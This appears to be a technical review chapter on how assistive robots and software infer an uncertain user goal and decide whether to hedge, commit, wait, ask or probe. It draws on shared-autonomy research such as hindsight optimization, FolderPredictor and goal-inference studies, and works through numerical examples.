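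This choice conflicts with their reason for not gathering information, which is that the user will keep supplying inputs. The conflict does little harm as long as the robot recalculates everything after each input, because it then carries out only the first small step of any plan.

Hindsight optimization underestimates costs, because no assistant that is unsure of the goal can do better on average than one that knows it. It also assumes the goal will soon be revealed anyway, so it always treats an action that reveals the goal but makes no progress toward any candidate as a waste of time. Javdani and colleagues point to work in other domains where information was easy to get and QMDP performed about as well as methods that deliberately gather information.

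### From scores to a movement

A robot arm can move in any direction, so it can't compare every action in a table. Javdani and colleagues instead calculate the direction in which the weighted cost falls fastest and move the arm that way. The cost has two parts. The first adds a constant amount for every moment the arm is far from the goal, an amount that shrinks to zero as the arm gets close. The second is the square of the difference between the robot's movement and the one the user commanded.

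While the arm is far from all the goals, the remaining cost grows in proportion to distance. To a first approximation, the best movement is then

a = D(u) + k Σ b(g) n_g

D(u) is the movement that the user's input u would produce on its own, n_g is a unit vector pointing toward goal g, and k sets the strength of the help. Each goal pulls the arm toward itself with a strength proportional to the belief in that goal, regardless of its distance.

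In the feeding example, the three pulls add up to one pointing about 26 degrees left of straight ahead, between the potato at 16 degrees and the carrot at 53. This combined pull is 83% as strong as it would be if the assistant were certain of the goal, even though no goal has a probability above 50%. A blending robot that set its share of control to the gap between the two highest probabilities would take only a 20% share.

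Blending passes on only a fraction (1 − α) of the user's command. Here the arm always receives the full command, plus the robot's help. A user who pushes harder than k can overrule the help whatever the robot's belief about the goal, but users did not feel more in control than they did with blending.

Javdani and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand and two goals. When the hand is directly between the goals, the pulls toward them point in opposite directions, so the strength of the help equals the difference between the two goals' probabilities. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the hand moves toward the more likely goal at a fifth of full strength, and if they are equal, there is no help. When the hand is farther back, both pulls are partly forward, so the hand moves forward even if the goals are equally likely.

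A recorded trial with several objects on a table shows the same behavior. Before the user gave any input, the arm moved to the position with the lowest expected cost, and the robot's beliefs stayed the same. When the user pushed forward, its beliefs in the objects ahead rose, and a push to the left shifted them again. The robot rotated its hand to grasp one object only once its belief in that object dominated. A hedging robot can thus commit to a movement one part at a time, as evidence for each part comes in.

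### Several ways to reach one goal

A person who wants a cup usually doesn't mind whether the robot grasps it from the left or the right. Javdani and colleagues call each acceptable way of reaching a goal a *target*. In their example, a ball has 16 targets, each a different hand pose.

The cost of a goal is the cost of its cheapest target:

V_g(x) = min V_κ(x)

V_κ(x) is the cost-to-go from position x to target κ, and the minimum is over all the targets of goal g. If the left grasp of a cup is 6 cm away and the right grasp is 10 cm away, the cost of the cup is 6. Averaging the two costs would give 8, and would pull the hand toward a point between the grasps where it might not be able to hold the cup. The assistant should average across goals because only one is right and it doesn't know which, but take the minimum across a goal's targets because any of them would achieve the goal.

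Javdani and colleagues prove that this shortcut is exact when the robot's movements have predictable results. Reaching the goal can't cost more than reaching its lowest-cost target, because the robot can always follow the best path there, and it can't cost less, because the robot has to finish at one of the targets. The robot can therefore calculate the cost of each target separately and use the lowest.

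Inferring the goal requires a slightly different rule, because the user may be heading for any of the targets, not only the one with the lowest cost. Javdani and colleagues combine the targets' costs with a *soft minimum*, −log Σ exp(−V_κ). For two targets that each have a cost of 6, the soft minimum is about 5.3. It is lower than 6 because the second target gives the user another way to reach the goal, and so another explanation for the same movement. In their experiments, they used the ordinary minimum instead to save computing time.

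### How the timing of evidence changes the threshold

Moving toward several goals at once is useful only if the assistant learns which one is right before it has to choose. Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0), goal A is at (10, 3) and goal B is at (10, −3), with distances in centimeters. A hand that commits to A travels 10.44 cm if the user wants A. A hand that hedges moves straight ahead, closer to both goals, and turns when it becomes clear which one the user wants.

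If the goal becomes clear halfway, the hedging hand is at (5, 0) with 5.83 cm left, for a total of 10.83 cm. The hand that committed to A is at (5, 1.5). If the user wants B, it has to turn back and travels 11.95 cm in total. Compared with hedging, committing to A saves 0.39 cm if the user wants A and adds 1.12 cm if the user wants B. By the break-even rule, committing is better only if the belief in A is above 1.12/(0.39 + 1.12), or about 74%.

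If the goal becomes clear only on arrival, the hedging hand is at (10, 0) and has to move 3 cm sideways, for a total of 13 cm. If the hand wrongly went to A, it has to move another 6 cm to B, for a total of 16.44 cm. Compared with hedging, committing to the right goal now saves 2.56 cm and committing to the wrong one adds 3.44 cm, so committing is better when the chance of being right is above about 57%.

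| When the goal becomes clear | Hedging | Right commitment | Wrong commitment | Belief needed to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a quarter of the way | 10.58 | 10.44 | 11.00 | 75% |
| Halfway | 10.83 | 10.44 | 11.95 | 74% |
| After three quarters of the way | 11.41 | 10.44 | 13.65 | 70% |
| On arrival | 13.00 | 10.44 | 16.44 | 57% |

The goals are in the same positions in every row, but the belief needed to commit falls from 75% to 57% because a hedging hand benefits less from evidence that arrives later. To set the threshold, a designer therefore has to measure how soon the goals can be distinguished from users' inputs, as well as consider how hard it is to recover from committing to the wrong goal.

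The choice also matters more the later the goal becomes clear. A wrong commitment makes the path 4% longer than hedging would if the goal becomes clear a quarter of the way along, and 26% longer if it becomes clear on arrival.

Hindsight optimization can also steer between going straight ahead and going straight to A. At a 74% belief that the goal is A, it starts the hand about 8 degrees toward A, which lies at about 17 degrees. If the hand keeps this direction until the goal becomes clear halfway, the expected path is 10.74 cm, compared with 10.83 cm for either of those two plans.

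If the goal becomes clear only on arrival, the best route ends between the goals, a little nearer to A, until the estimated probability that A is the goal passes about 64%. Above that, going straight to A is better than any route between the goals.

### Hauser's planner and the squared distance

Robots could assist users under a distribution of possible goals before Javdani and colleagues introduced their method. In *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks* (Hauser, 2012), a user controlled a robot arm that moved in six dimensions with a mouse that moved in two. The task could be one of a few types, such as reaching for something or picking it up, and each type could have any target position, so there were infinitely many possible goals, as the 2013 journal version emphasizes. The predictor estimated the task type and target, and the planner kept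 updating the arm's path to match. In simulations, the arm reached fixed targets faster and followed moving ones more closely than with comparable techniques.

Hauser's planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, assuming it will learn nothing more about the goal. It follows the path for a while, updates its estimate and plans again. Hindsight optimization instead assumes the goal will become clear immediately. In the two-goal example, the goal becomes clear over time, and both methods approximate this by replanning often.

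The two methods also use different cost functions. Javdani and colleagues explain that Hauser uses the squared distance to the target because it makes the calculation fast. The expected squared distance from a point to the target equals the squared distance to the average target position, plus a constant that depends on how spread out the possible targets are. The planner can therefore aim at the average position and ignore the rest of the distribution, even if there are infinitely many possible targets.

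Suppose the beliefs are 60% for A at (10, 3) and 40% for B at (10, −3), so the average position is (10, 0.6). The hand starts in the same direction under both costs because A and B are equally far from the starting point. With squared distance, it stops at (10, 0.6), between the two goals. With plain distance, the pull toward A is still stronger there, 0.6 against 0.4, so the hand continues to A.

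Squared distance also gives distant goals more influence, because each goal's pull grows with its distance. A goal that the robot considers 10% likely and that is 90 cm away pulls as hard as a goal that it considers 90% likely and that is 10 cm away. If they lie in opposite directions, the robot doesn't move, even though it is 90% sure of the closer one. With plain distance, the closer goal pulls nine times as hard as the farther one.

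Javdani and colleagues' cost behaves like squared distance very near a goal, so the pull toward the goal weakens as the hand approaches. Their method works with any cost for which the robot can compute the cost-to-go, so a designer can also add a penalty for collisions or slow turns. Hauser's shortcut of aiming at the average does not work with such costs.

### FolderPredictor

The same calculation works for choosing which folder to open for a user on a computer. *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) describes FolderPredictor, a program that changes the window Windows programs show when a user opens or saves a file. The window normally starts in the folder the user opened last. FolderPredictor starts it in the folder from which the user is likely to need the fewest clicks.

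Suppose the user wants one of three folders that share a parent, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. One click takes the user up to the parent folder or down to a subfolder.

| Folder the user wants | Probability | Clicks if the window opens in the likeliest folder | Clicks if it opens in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest folder | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Second folder | 35% | 2 | 1 |
| Third folder | 25% | 2 | 1 |
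| Expected clicks | | 1.2 | 1.0 |

An assistant that is unsure which of several subfolders the user wants can open their parent folder. The user never wants the parent itself, but can reach any of the subfolders from it in one click. Opening the likeliest subfolder instead saves that click if the guess is right and adds one if it is wrong, so it takes fewer clicks on average only if that subfolder's probability is above 50%.

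The real program also shows two shortcuts to other folders, which take one click each. With shortcuts to the second and third folders, opening the most likely folder takes 0.6 clicks on average, fewer than opening the parent. The parent becomes the better choice again when there are too many folders for the shortcuts to cover, which happens with more than four folders if all are equally likely.

FolderPredictor chooses all three folders together. For each folder f the user might want, it calculates

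min(L(a₁, f), L(a₂, f) + 1, L(a₃, f) + 1)

L is the number of clicks between two folders, a₁ is the folder where the window opens, and a₂ and a₃ are the shortcuts. The program weights this cost by the probability of each f and picks the set of three folders with the lowest total. It considers every folder the user has opened for the current task and all the folders above those.

Bao and colleagues give the example of a student whose course folder holds nine presentation folders and seven homework folders. If the student is equally likely to want any of the sixteen, the best choice is to start in the folder that contains the presentation folders, with a shortcut to the one that contains the homework folders. The student then needs about 1.4 clicks on average, compared with at least 1.8 when starting in any of the sixteen, even with the best shortcuts.

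The assumption behind hindsight optimization is true here because, after the window opens, the user makes all the remaining clicks and already knows which folder to look for. The program can therefore count the clicks needed to finish as if the goal were known, provided that the user takes the shortest route.

The program estimates the probabilities from the user's habits. It relies on a companion system called TaskTracer, in which users say which task they are working on. Each time the user opens or saves a file, the program multiplies the weights of all the folders used for that task by 0.85 and adds 1 to the weight of the folder just used. If the user opens folder X twice and then folder Y once, X has a weight of 1.57 and Y has a weight of 1, which gives probabilities of 61% and 39%. Old habits and mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, therefore gradually lose influence.

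### How well FolderPredictor worked

Bao and colleagues tested FolderPredictor on two professors and two graduate students, who used it for between 4 and 12 months. They compared the number of clicks needed from the folder it opened, or from its shortcuts, with the number needed from the folder Windows would have opened. Over 3,228 cases, FolderPredictor reduced the average by 49.9%. Its average also fell with use, from 1.6 clicks over the first ten predictions for a task to 0.7 over the 71st to 80th.

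Windows opened exactly the right folder more often than FolderPredictor, about half the time, but about 40% of its guesses left the user more than three clicks away. FolderPredictor's guesses were at most three clicks away about 90% of the time. A designer who measured only how often each program guessed right would have chosen Windows, which required twice as many clicks.

Bao and colleagues calculated the 49.9% saving by assuming that users always know where a folder is and take the shortest route to it. They think this assumption understates the benefit, since people forget where they keep their files. But the click count leaves out the time users need to work out where the window has opened. One professor supplied more than half of the cases, so the average depends heavily on that person's folders.

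In *FolderPredictor* (2010), Bao and Dietterich asked whether the program hedged too much. They collected four weeks of file use from office workers at Intel and replayed 1,232 cases from six of those workers with different versions of the program. A version that always opened the most likely folder, and used the original calculation only for the shortcuts, took more clicks on average than the original. They also suggest that a wrong guess is worse than the click count shows, because a user who lands in the parent folder can see the right folder in the list, while a user who lands in a neighboring folder gets no hint that the right one is nearby.

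The best version opened the folder that the user had last used in the same program, such as Word, and again used the original calculation for the shortcuts. It reduced clicks by a further 10% compared with the original (p = 0.05) and did best for all six people. The gain came from cases where the original left the user one or two clicks away from the right folder and the new version opened it at once. Most of the other differences between versions were not statistically significant.

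If the program's probabilities had been accurate, no other choice of three folders could have beaten the original on average, so the result suggests that the probabilities were wrong. With a factor of 0.85, the weights for a task with a long history add up to about 6.7, so a folder the user has just opened for the first time gets a probability of only about 15%. People seem to return to the folder they just used much more often than that, since the most recent folder was the right one about 53% of the time.

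Bao and Dietterich also expected the last-used folder to be a poor guess just after the user switched tasks, so they tried a version that returned to the original calculation for the first file of each new task, but it did worse. They suggest this happened because consecutive tasks often share folders and because users forget to tell the program they have switched. When users forget, the program calculates the expected clicks for the wrong task.

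## What to do when no action serves every goal

FolderPredictor can hedge by opening a parent folder, but a robot hand midway between two cups has no such place to go.

### Stalling between two goals

Suppose cup A is 10 cm to the left of the hand and cup B is 10 cm to the right. The hand moves at 1 cm per second, and the assistant considers each cup equally likely to be the user's goal, so the pulls toward them cancel. Hindsight optimization treats waiting for a second as losing only that second, and the same calculation gives the same result a second later. If the user gives no input, the hand can stay there indefinitely.

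Instead of waiting, the assistant could pick a cup at random. If the goal becomes clear after t seconds, with t up to 10, a hand that waited needs 10 + t seconds. A hand that guessed needs 10 seconds if it was right and 10 + 2t if it was wrong, which also averages 10 + t. If the goal takes longer than 10 seconds to become clear, guessing is faster on average, because the hand has reached a cup by then and the user can accept or refuse it. Travel time alone therefore gives no reason to wait, but a wrong reach usually causes other problems, since the user may have to push against the arm and may stop trusting it.

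Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, recorded a stall of this kind. Twelve people at home steered a laboratory robot arm toward one of two cups, assisted by Javdani and colleagues' method. The arm started midway between the cups, and the joystick could move it along only one axis at a time. Participants usually began by moving forward and turning the gripper to face the cups, which both goals required. The method began helping with the forward movement early, but when it predicted the goal from the joystick alone, it gave no sideways help for about 20 seconds. So a hedging arm can make progress along one axis while it stalls on another. The researchers chose the starting position to produce this situation, so the 20 seconds indicates how long a stall can last, but not how often stalls happen.

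### When the average of two good plans is a bad plan

An assistant can also fail by taking a middle course that suits nobody. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) analyzed vehicles, such as wheelchairs, that a passenger and an automatic controller steer together, and pointed out that a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

Suppose a pillar blocks everything within 20 cm of the center line. The passenger plans to pass 30 cm to the left of the line, and the controller's best path passes 30 cm to the right. If the controller's share of control is α, the blended path passes 60α − 30 cm to the right of the line, which hits the pillar for any α between 0.17 and 0.83. A smaller α gives the passenger almost no help, and a larger one overrides the passenger's safe choice.

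Trautman's alternative keeps several safe paths and weights each by how close it is to the passenger's predicted path. Suppose the controller prefers a safe path on the right to one on the left by 70% to 30%, but the right path is 60 cm from the passenger's and the left one is 5 cm away. If the weight falls off with distance as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the left path gets about 97% of the total, so the wheelchair goes left. The designer doesn't have to choose an α.

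Trautman proves that blending gives the best result when the passenger and the controller each have only one likely path, but not always when either has several. He also objects to systems that use the passenger's inputs to predict a goal, plan toward that goal and then blend the plan with the same inputs, because this counts the inputs twice. His results are mathematical, and he ran no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that other researchers have since applied his framework to wheelchair navigation, and that designers still often start from linear blending.

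In Trautman's analysis, the two plans belong to the passenger and the controller, but the same problem arises when the route to one candidate goal passes left of the pillar and the route to another passes right. Averaging the two movements steers into the pillar. An assistant can avoid this by averaging each action's cost under the two goals, provided the costs include collisions, because hitting the pillar has a high cost under both. Javdani and colleagues' formula for the arm's movement adds up straight pulls toward the goals, which is safe only where no obstacles are in the way. Near obstacles, a hedging assistant should score each available action and choose one.

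### What knowing the goal is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an assistant can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. Hindsight optimization never takes an action just to gain information, so a designer has to calculate this value separately.

The gain G from a right commitment, the loss L from a wrong one and the chance p of being wrong are enough to calculate what the assistant should pay. Without more information, it can commit, which yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, or give no help, which yields nothing. With certainty, it gains G. The difference between G and the better of the first two options is

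value of knowing the goal = min(G, p(G + L))

The table shows this value in seconds for a G of 4 seconds and the two losses from the feeding example.

| Belief in the leading goal | If a wrong commitment loses 10 s | If a wrong commitment loses 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 89% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When an assistant is 80% sure of the user's goal, a question that takes 3 seconds to answer is worth asking only if a mistake would be serious. These values are upper limits, because a real answer can be unclear or wrong.

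### Waiting for the user to reveal the goal

Users often show which goal they want through their input, and they tend to do so when the assistant needs to know. Aronson and Admoni point out that while the best movement is the same for every goal, the assistant can't infer the goal from the user's input, but it doesn't need to know the goal yet. Once the best movements differ, a user who steers well gives different inputs for different goals.

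Aronson and Admoni turn this into a bound on *regret*, which measures how much worse the assistant's action is than the best action for the user's true goal. They make these assumptions:

- The user has one of two candidate goals, and the set of possible actions is finite.
- The user is noisily optimal, so each input follows the exponential model used for inferring goals.
- The user can choose the best action for that goal.
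- The assistant updates its belief from the input and acts by hindsight optimization.

Let n be the number of actions, R_min the regret of the least harmful mistake and R_max the regret of the worst one. Once R_min is large enough for the assistant to copy the user's best action whenever the user takes it,

expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min)/(n − 1))

As R_min grows, the expected regret falls toward zero, as long as R_max grows more slowly than exponentially in R_min. With ten actions and an R_max three times as large as R_min, the bound on expected regret is 3.3 for an R_min of 2, 0.86 for 5, and 0.01 for 10. When mistakes matter more, each one does more harm, but the user is also less likely to give a misleading input, and this second effect is stronger.

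The result is reassuring about serious mistakes but much weaker for moderate ones. With an R_min of 2, the bound is 3.3, more than half of the worst possible regret of 6. The bound also covers one action at a time, so it doesn't count the time the assistant spends waiting.

The third assumption often fails on real robots. A two-axis joystick can't command six kinds of movement at once, so the user switches between modes. If the best movement is diagonal, the user can perform only one part of it at a time, and may start with the part that both goals share. The user is then doing as well as the joystick allows, but the assistant can't tell from this movement which goal the user wants. This caused the 20-second delay in the cup study.

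Aronson and Admoni tried to predict the user's goal sooner with eye tracking, since people often look at an object before they reach for it. In 21 of the 47 trials that combined gaze with the joystick, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds. In those trials, sideways help began earlier and participants finished faster than with joystick-based prediction. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one, because the participants' gaze determined which trials were in this group. Over all trials, adding gaze brought no significant improvement.

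Assistance that relied on gaze alone was slower than either alternative. When a participant glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it. The participant then looked at that cup to avoid hitting it, which strengthened the wrong prediction. Participants found this error nearly impossible to correct, and some changed their goal to suit the robot. Aronson and Admoni suggest that a system could use gaze for an early prediction, then ignore gaze once the joystick input distinguishes the goals.

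### When the user's best action fits two goals

A user with full control over their actions can also fail to make the goal clear. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked and two remain. The person may want shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

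The person places a block at the side. Someone who wants A would always do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time, so the move is only twice as likely under A. This is true even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes. If its belief in A was b before the move, it is now

2b / (1 + b)

| Belief in A before the move | Belief in A after the move |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
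| 20% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

If the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, it still considers B more likely after this move, so it completes B by placing its own block on top. If the person instead starts with a block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it by placing its block at the side. The person has no move that leads to A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

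They derive the cap for any number of goals. A perfectly rational user is equally likely to choose any of the best actions for their goal, so each has a probability of 1 divided by the number of best actions, and every other action has a probability of zero. The robot's belief in a goal after one action therefore stays below 100% whenever that action is also best for another goal the robot considers possible. If the same actions are best for both goals, the belief doesn't change, as with the two neighboring bites that both lay to the left.

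The cap applies to a single action. A joystick user who keeps making moves that are twice as likely under one goal as under another will eventually make the robot confident in that goal. The block builder can't make another move to clarify the goal, because the robot's next block finishes the shape.

The robot can resolve this by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. A person who wants B can place either the top block or the side block first, but only the top block would rule out A. A robot that expects people to use this signal can interpret a side block as a request for A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible joint result in games where each goal has signaling actions that no other goal shares and signaling doesn't make the person's task harder. The computation time is proportional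 to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations on the block example, so how real people would behave is an open question. Suppose the robot correctly believes at the start that 80% of people want B. The ordinary robot builds the wrong shape for the 20% of people who want A. If nobody thinks about signaling, half of the people who want B start at the side, and the new robot misreads them and builds the wrong shape for 40% of all people. It beats the ordinary robot only if more than half of the people who want B deliberately signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of concern. They reply that even if the robot's model of people is inaccurate, the new robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

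### Probing with a proposal

If the user's unprompted actions don't reveal the goal, the assistant can do something that makes the user react. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes, such as an edit to a program or a design, which the user accepts or rejects. They assume that a larger change is harder to check, so users may reject even a good one. In their model,

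chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρd²)))

ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change, d is its size, ρ is how hard the user finds it to check changes, and κ is how consistently the user's responses follow the other three quantities.

Their Probe-Commit task has two possible goals and a halfway point on the way to each. The assistant can make two proposals. The right goal is worth 5 to the user, the wrong one 4, the halfway point to the right goal 1, and the halfway point to the wrong goal −3. With the default settings, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the formula gives these chances:

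| Proposal | Gain | Size | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, from the start | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Wrong goal, from the start | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Halfway to the right goal | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Halfway to the wrong goal | −3 | 1 | 3% |
| Right goal, after accepting the wrong one | 1 | 4 | 0.1% |

If the assistant proposes a goal at once, the user will probably accept it even if it is the wrong one, so the assistant learns almost nothing from the acceptance. Correcting the goal later then requires a large change for a small benefit, and the user almost always rejects it. A halfway point is less attractive to the user, but the assistant learns much more about the goal from the user's response.

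Zhu and colleagues' planner, PROSE-PLAN, computes how its beliefs would change after each of the two possible responses to its first proposal, then chooses that proposal to make the second as useful as possible. They compared it with a planner that looks only one proposal ahead and a "belief-frozen" planner that looks two ahead but plans as if the first response won't change its beliefs. They ran each planner 200 times with simulated users.

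| Planner | Reached the right goal | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal ahead | 55.0% | 4.53 |
| Belief-frozen | 55.5% | 4.54 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 81.5% | 4.73 |
| Planner that knows the user | 99.5% | 4.98 |

PROSE-PLAN proposed a halfway point first in every run, and the other two uninformed planners never did. This probe raised PROSE-PLAN's average belief in the right goal from 50% to 73%. The value to the user rose by only 0.2 out of 5, because the wrong goal was almost as good as the right one. When the researchers changed the setup so that the user disliked the wrong halfway point less, responses to it revealed less about the user's goal. PROSE-PLAN then stopped probing and did about as well as the other two.

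A second task, Branching Corridor, gave the assistant five proposals to guide the user along a shared path and then down one of four branches. When changes were hard to check, PROSE-PLAN succeeded in 51.5% of runs and the belief-frozen planner in 76.5%. Two planners that looked one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5% and 20.0%, because they kept proposing distant goals that users rejected. When changes were easier to check, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage.

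Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already produce informative responses, so planning to learn is partly redundant. This explanation fits a tie better than a gap of 25 percentage points. In all these tests, the simulated users followed the same response formula that the planner used. Real users may reject changes for other reasons, which could make probing less effective.

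Probes also give less information than a clear answer. Suppose a probe on the feeding arm were as informative as a halfway proposal, and that committing to the right bite gains 4 seconds while committing to the wrong one loses 10. If two bites start out equally likely, the probe would gain about 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for certainty.

### Asking, and offers the user can ignore

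Asking the user directly can settle the matter at once, but the user has to notice the question, understand it, answer it and return to the task. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, add that people and computers often lack a common language for describing goals. A question that blocks the task until the user answers takes time whenever it appears, while a suggestion beside the task may take only a glance.

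Fern and Tadepalli's simplest model covers suggestions of the second kind. At each step, the assistant offers to help with one action. If the action suits the user's goal, the user accepts and gains one point. Otherwise, the user does something else and loses nothing. FolderPredictor is one of their examples. Choosing the best offers in this model is PSPACE-complete, but this result depends on chance affecting what happens after the user acts. In their hardest cases, the user's behavior reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

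Under a greedy rule, the assistant eliminates every goal that conflicts with what the user has done, then offers the action that suits the remaining goals with the highest combined probability. This hedges across goals, since two less likely goals that call for the same action can together be more probable than the most likely one.

Each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection eliminates those goals. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the action the user took instead, because the assistant would otherwise have offered that one. Only the goals suited by the user's action remain. After n rejections, the remaining goals have at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability, so a user whose goal started with probability q rejects at most log₂(1/q) offers.

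The average number of rejections is therefore at most the *entropy* of the goals, Σ q log₂(1/q), which measures in bits how uncertain the assistant was at the start. The entropy is about 1.5 for three goals with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, 4 for 16 equally likely folders, and just under 10 for 1,000 equally likely goals. The limit is higher if the assistant starts with inaccurate probabilities, but an assistant that treats all goals as equally likely is never rejected more than log₂ n times, where n is the number of goals. If each goal allows only one acceptable action at each step, the greedy rule is optimal.

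An assistant following the greedy rule never asks or probes on purpose, but it learns quickly because every rejection is evidence about the user's goal. The rule depends on users recognizing good help and being able to ignore bad help without effort. A list of shortcuts comes close to meeting both conditions. Bad help from a moving arm takes effort to undo, because someone has to bring the arm back. In the Probe-Commit task, users don't reliably recognize good help, and most accept the wrong goal.

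### A decision procedure

A designer can choose between these responses by estimating four quantities:

1. *Overlap between goals.* For each action, calculate how much more it costs on average than the best action for the true goal. In the earlier example with three bites, moving toward the potato costs about 1.5 cm more than knowing the goal would. If some action has a small extra cost, the assistant should take it and keep updating its belief.
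2. *Reversibility.* Measure G and L in trials with both right and wrong commitments, and include damage and the effort of correction in L. If wrong commitments are cheap to undo, guessing or probing becomes more attractive.
3. *Speed of evidence.* Use recordings of users to measure how long their inputs take to distinguish the goals. The cost of waiting, w, is the part of the gain that this delay uses up. If the user has stopped giving inputs, or the same inputs are best for both goals, waiting is useless.
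4. *Price of a question.* Measure the time from when the question appears until the user is working again, and call it q.

If no action serves all the plausible goals, the assistant should choose the option with the highest expected gain. This gain is (1 − p)G − pL for guessing, G − w for waiting, G − q for asking and zero for giving no help, where p is the probability that the guess is wrong and L is the loss if it is. In the table, a right guess gains 4 seconds (G), waiting loses 1.5 seconds (w) if the user is steering, and asking loses 3 seconds (q).

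| Situation | Guess | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 50%, wrong guess loses 10 s, user steering | −3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Belief 50%, wrong guess loses 10 s, user has let go | −3.0 | No evidence coming | 1.0 |
| Belief 90%, wrong guess loses 10 s, user steering | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Belief 90%, wrong guess loses 40 s, user steering | −0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The assistant should wait in the first and last cases, ask in the second, and guess in the third, where guessing is only slightly better than waiting. If asking took 5 seconds instead of 3, the assistant in the second case should give no help until the user moves again. A probe can be compared in the same way, by weighing the time it takes and any time or effort needed to undo it against its gain, which is smaller than G because the user's reaction rarely shows for certain which goal they have.

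## When the user's goal is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the assistant's list, even when the user wants something else. Suppose a feeding arm lists only a carrot and a potato as possible goals, but the user wants a cup of soup that the arm's camera missed. Someone who wanted the carrot would push the joystick toward the soup 2% of the time, and someone who wanted the potato would do so 1% of the time. After three such pushes, the arm's probability that the user wants the carrot rises from 50% to 89%, even though the user wants neither.

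The three pushes together have a probability of 8 in a million if the user wants the carrot and 1 in a million if the user wants the potato. Probabilities this small suggest that neither goal is right, but the rescaling step keeps only their ratio. An assistant that commits at 80% therefore heads for the carrot after the second push. A hedging assistant pulls the fork mostly toward the carrot and a little toward the potato, and aims none of its help at the soup.

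*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examines Javdani and colleagues' hedging method in a task without obstacles. The assistance drives the system toward the average position of the listed goals, weighted by its belief about which one the user wants. The user can move that point only by changing the belief, and the point always lies between the listed goals. If the listed goals are a carrot and a potato, both on the left, and the user wants the soup on the right, no input will make the assistance pull toward the soup.

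In 2025, Belsare and colleagues tested blending with an incomplete list by placing the missing object between two listed ones, close to both. The robot always had high confidence in a wrong object, and participants did significantly better with the joystick alone. One participant thought the task was impossible and called the robot "stuck in an infinite loop" because it kept switching between the two listed objects.

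A designer can add "something else" to the list of candidates. It needs its own likelihood, and the simplest choice is to treat every push as equally likely, which gives 12.5% for each direction of an eight-way joystick. In the table, this candidate starts at 10% and the two foods at 45% each.

| Pushes toward the soup | Belief in carrot, two candidates | Belief in carrot, three candidates | Belief in "something else" |
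|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 35% | 48% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 87% |
| 3 | 89% | 2% | 98% |

If the user does want the carrot, and each push is 30% likely under the carrot and 15% likely under the potato, the belief in "something else" falls to 3% after two pushes. The extra candidate can therefore stop wrong help with little downside, but it gives the arm no direction to move in.

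Making the list of candidate goals longer is hard. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that the full set of things a person might do with a robot arm includes "throw the mustard" and "push the microwave", so shared-autonomy systems consider only the goals that are plausible in the current scene. The system must separately ensure that this smaller set includes the true goal before inference can work.

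### Checking whether any listed goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measure how well each listed goal explains the user's path, without comparing it to the other goals. They use the exponential model with an extra parameter β:

p(ξ | g, β) ∝ exp(−β C_g(ξ))

With a high β, the model expects nearly perfect steering toward the goal. With a β of zero, all paths are equally likely. Earlier methods usually fix β at 1, but Zurek and colleagues estimate it separately for each goal:

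β = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × extra cost)

The extra cost comes from the user's detour, and Dragan and Srinivasa's path-based predictor also uses it. Zurek and colleagues add a constant to it, which keeps β finite when the user has steered perfectly. Dividing by the number of time steps matters because small errors add up over a long path even when the user is heading for a listed goal.

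The robot then blends toward the most likely goal, and its share of control is

α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

Suppose the user has steered an arm for ten time steps in three dimensions, and the extra cost is 30 for the carrot and 35 for the potato. With β fixed at 1, the path is about 150 times as likely under the carrot, so the robot's belief in the carrot is over 99%. The estimated β, ignoring the added constant, is 15/30 = 0.5 for the carrot and 15/35 = 0.43 for the potato. Both are below 1, so the robot takes no control. If the extra cost for the carrot were 5, its estimated β would be 3 and the robot would take two thirds of the control.

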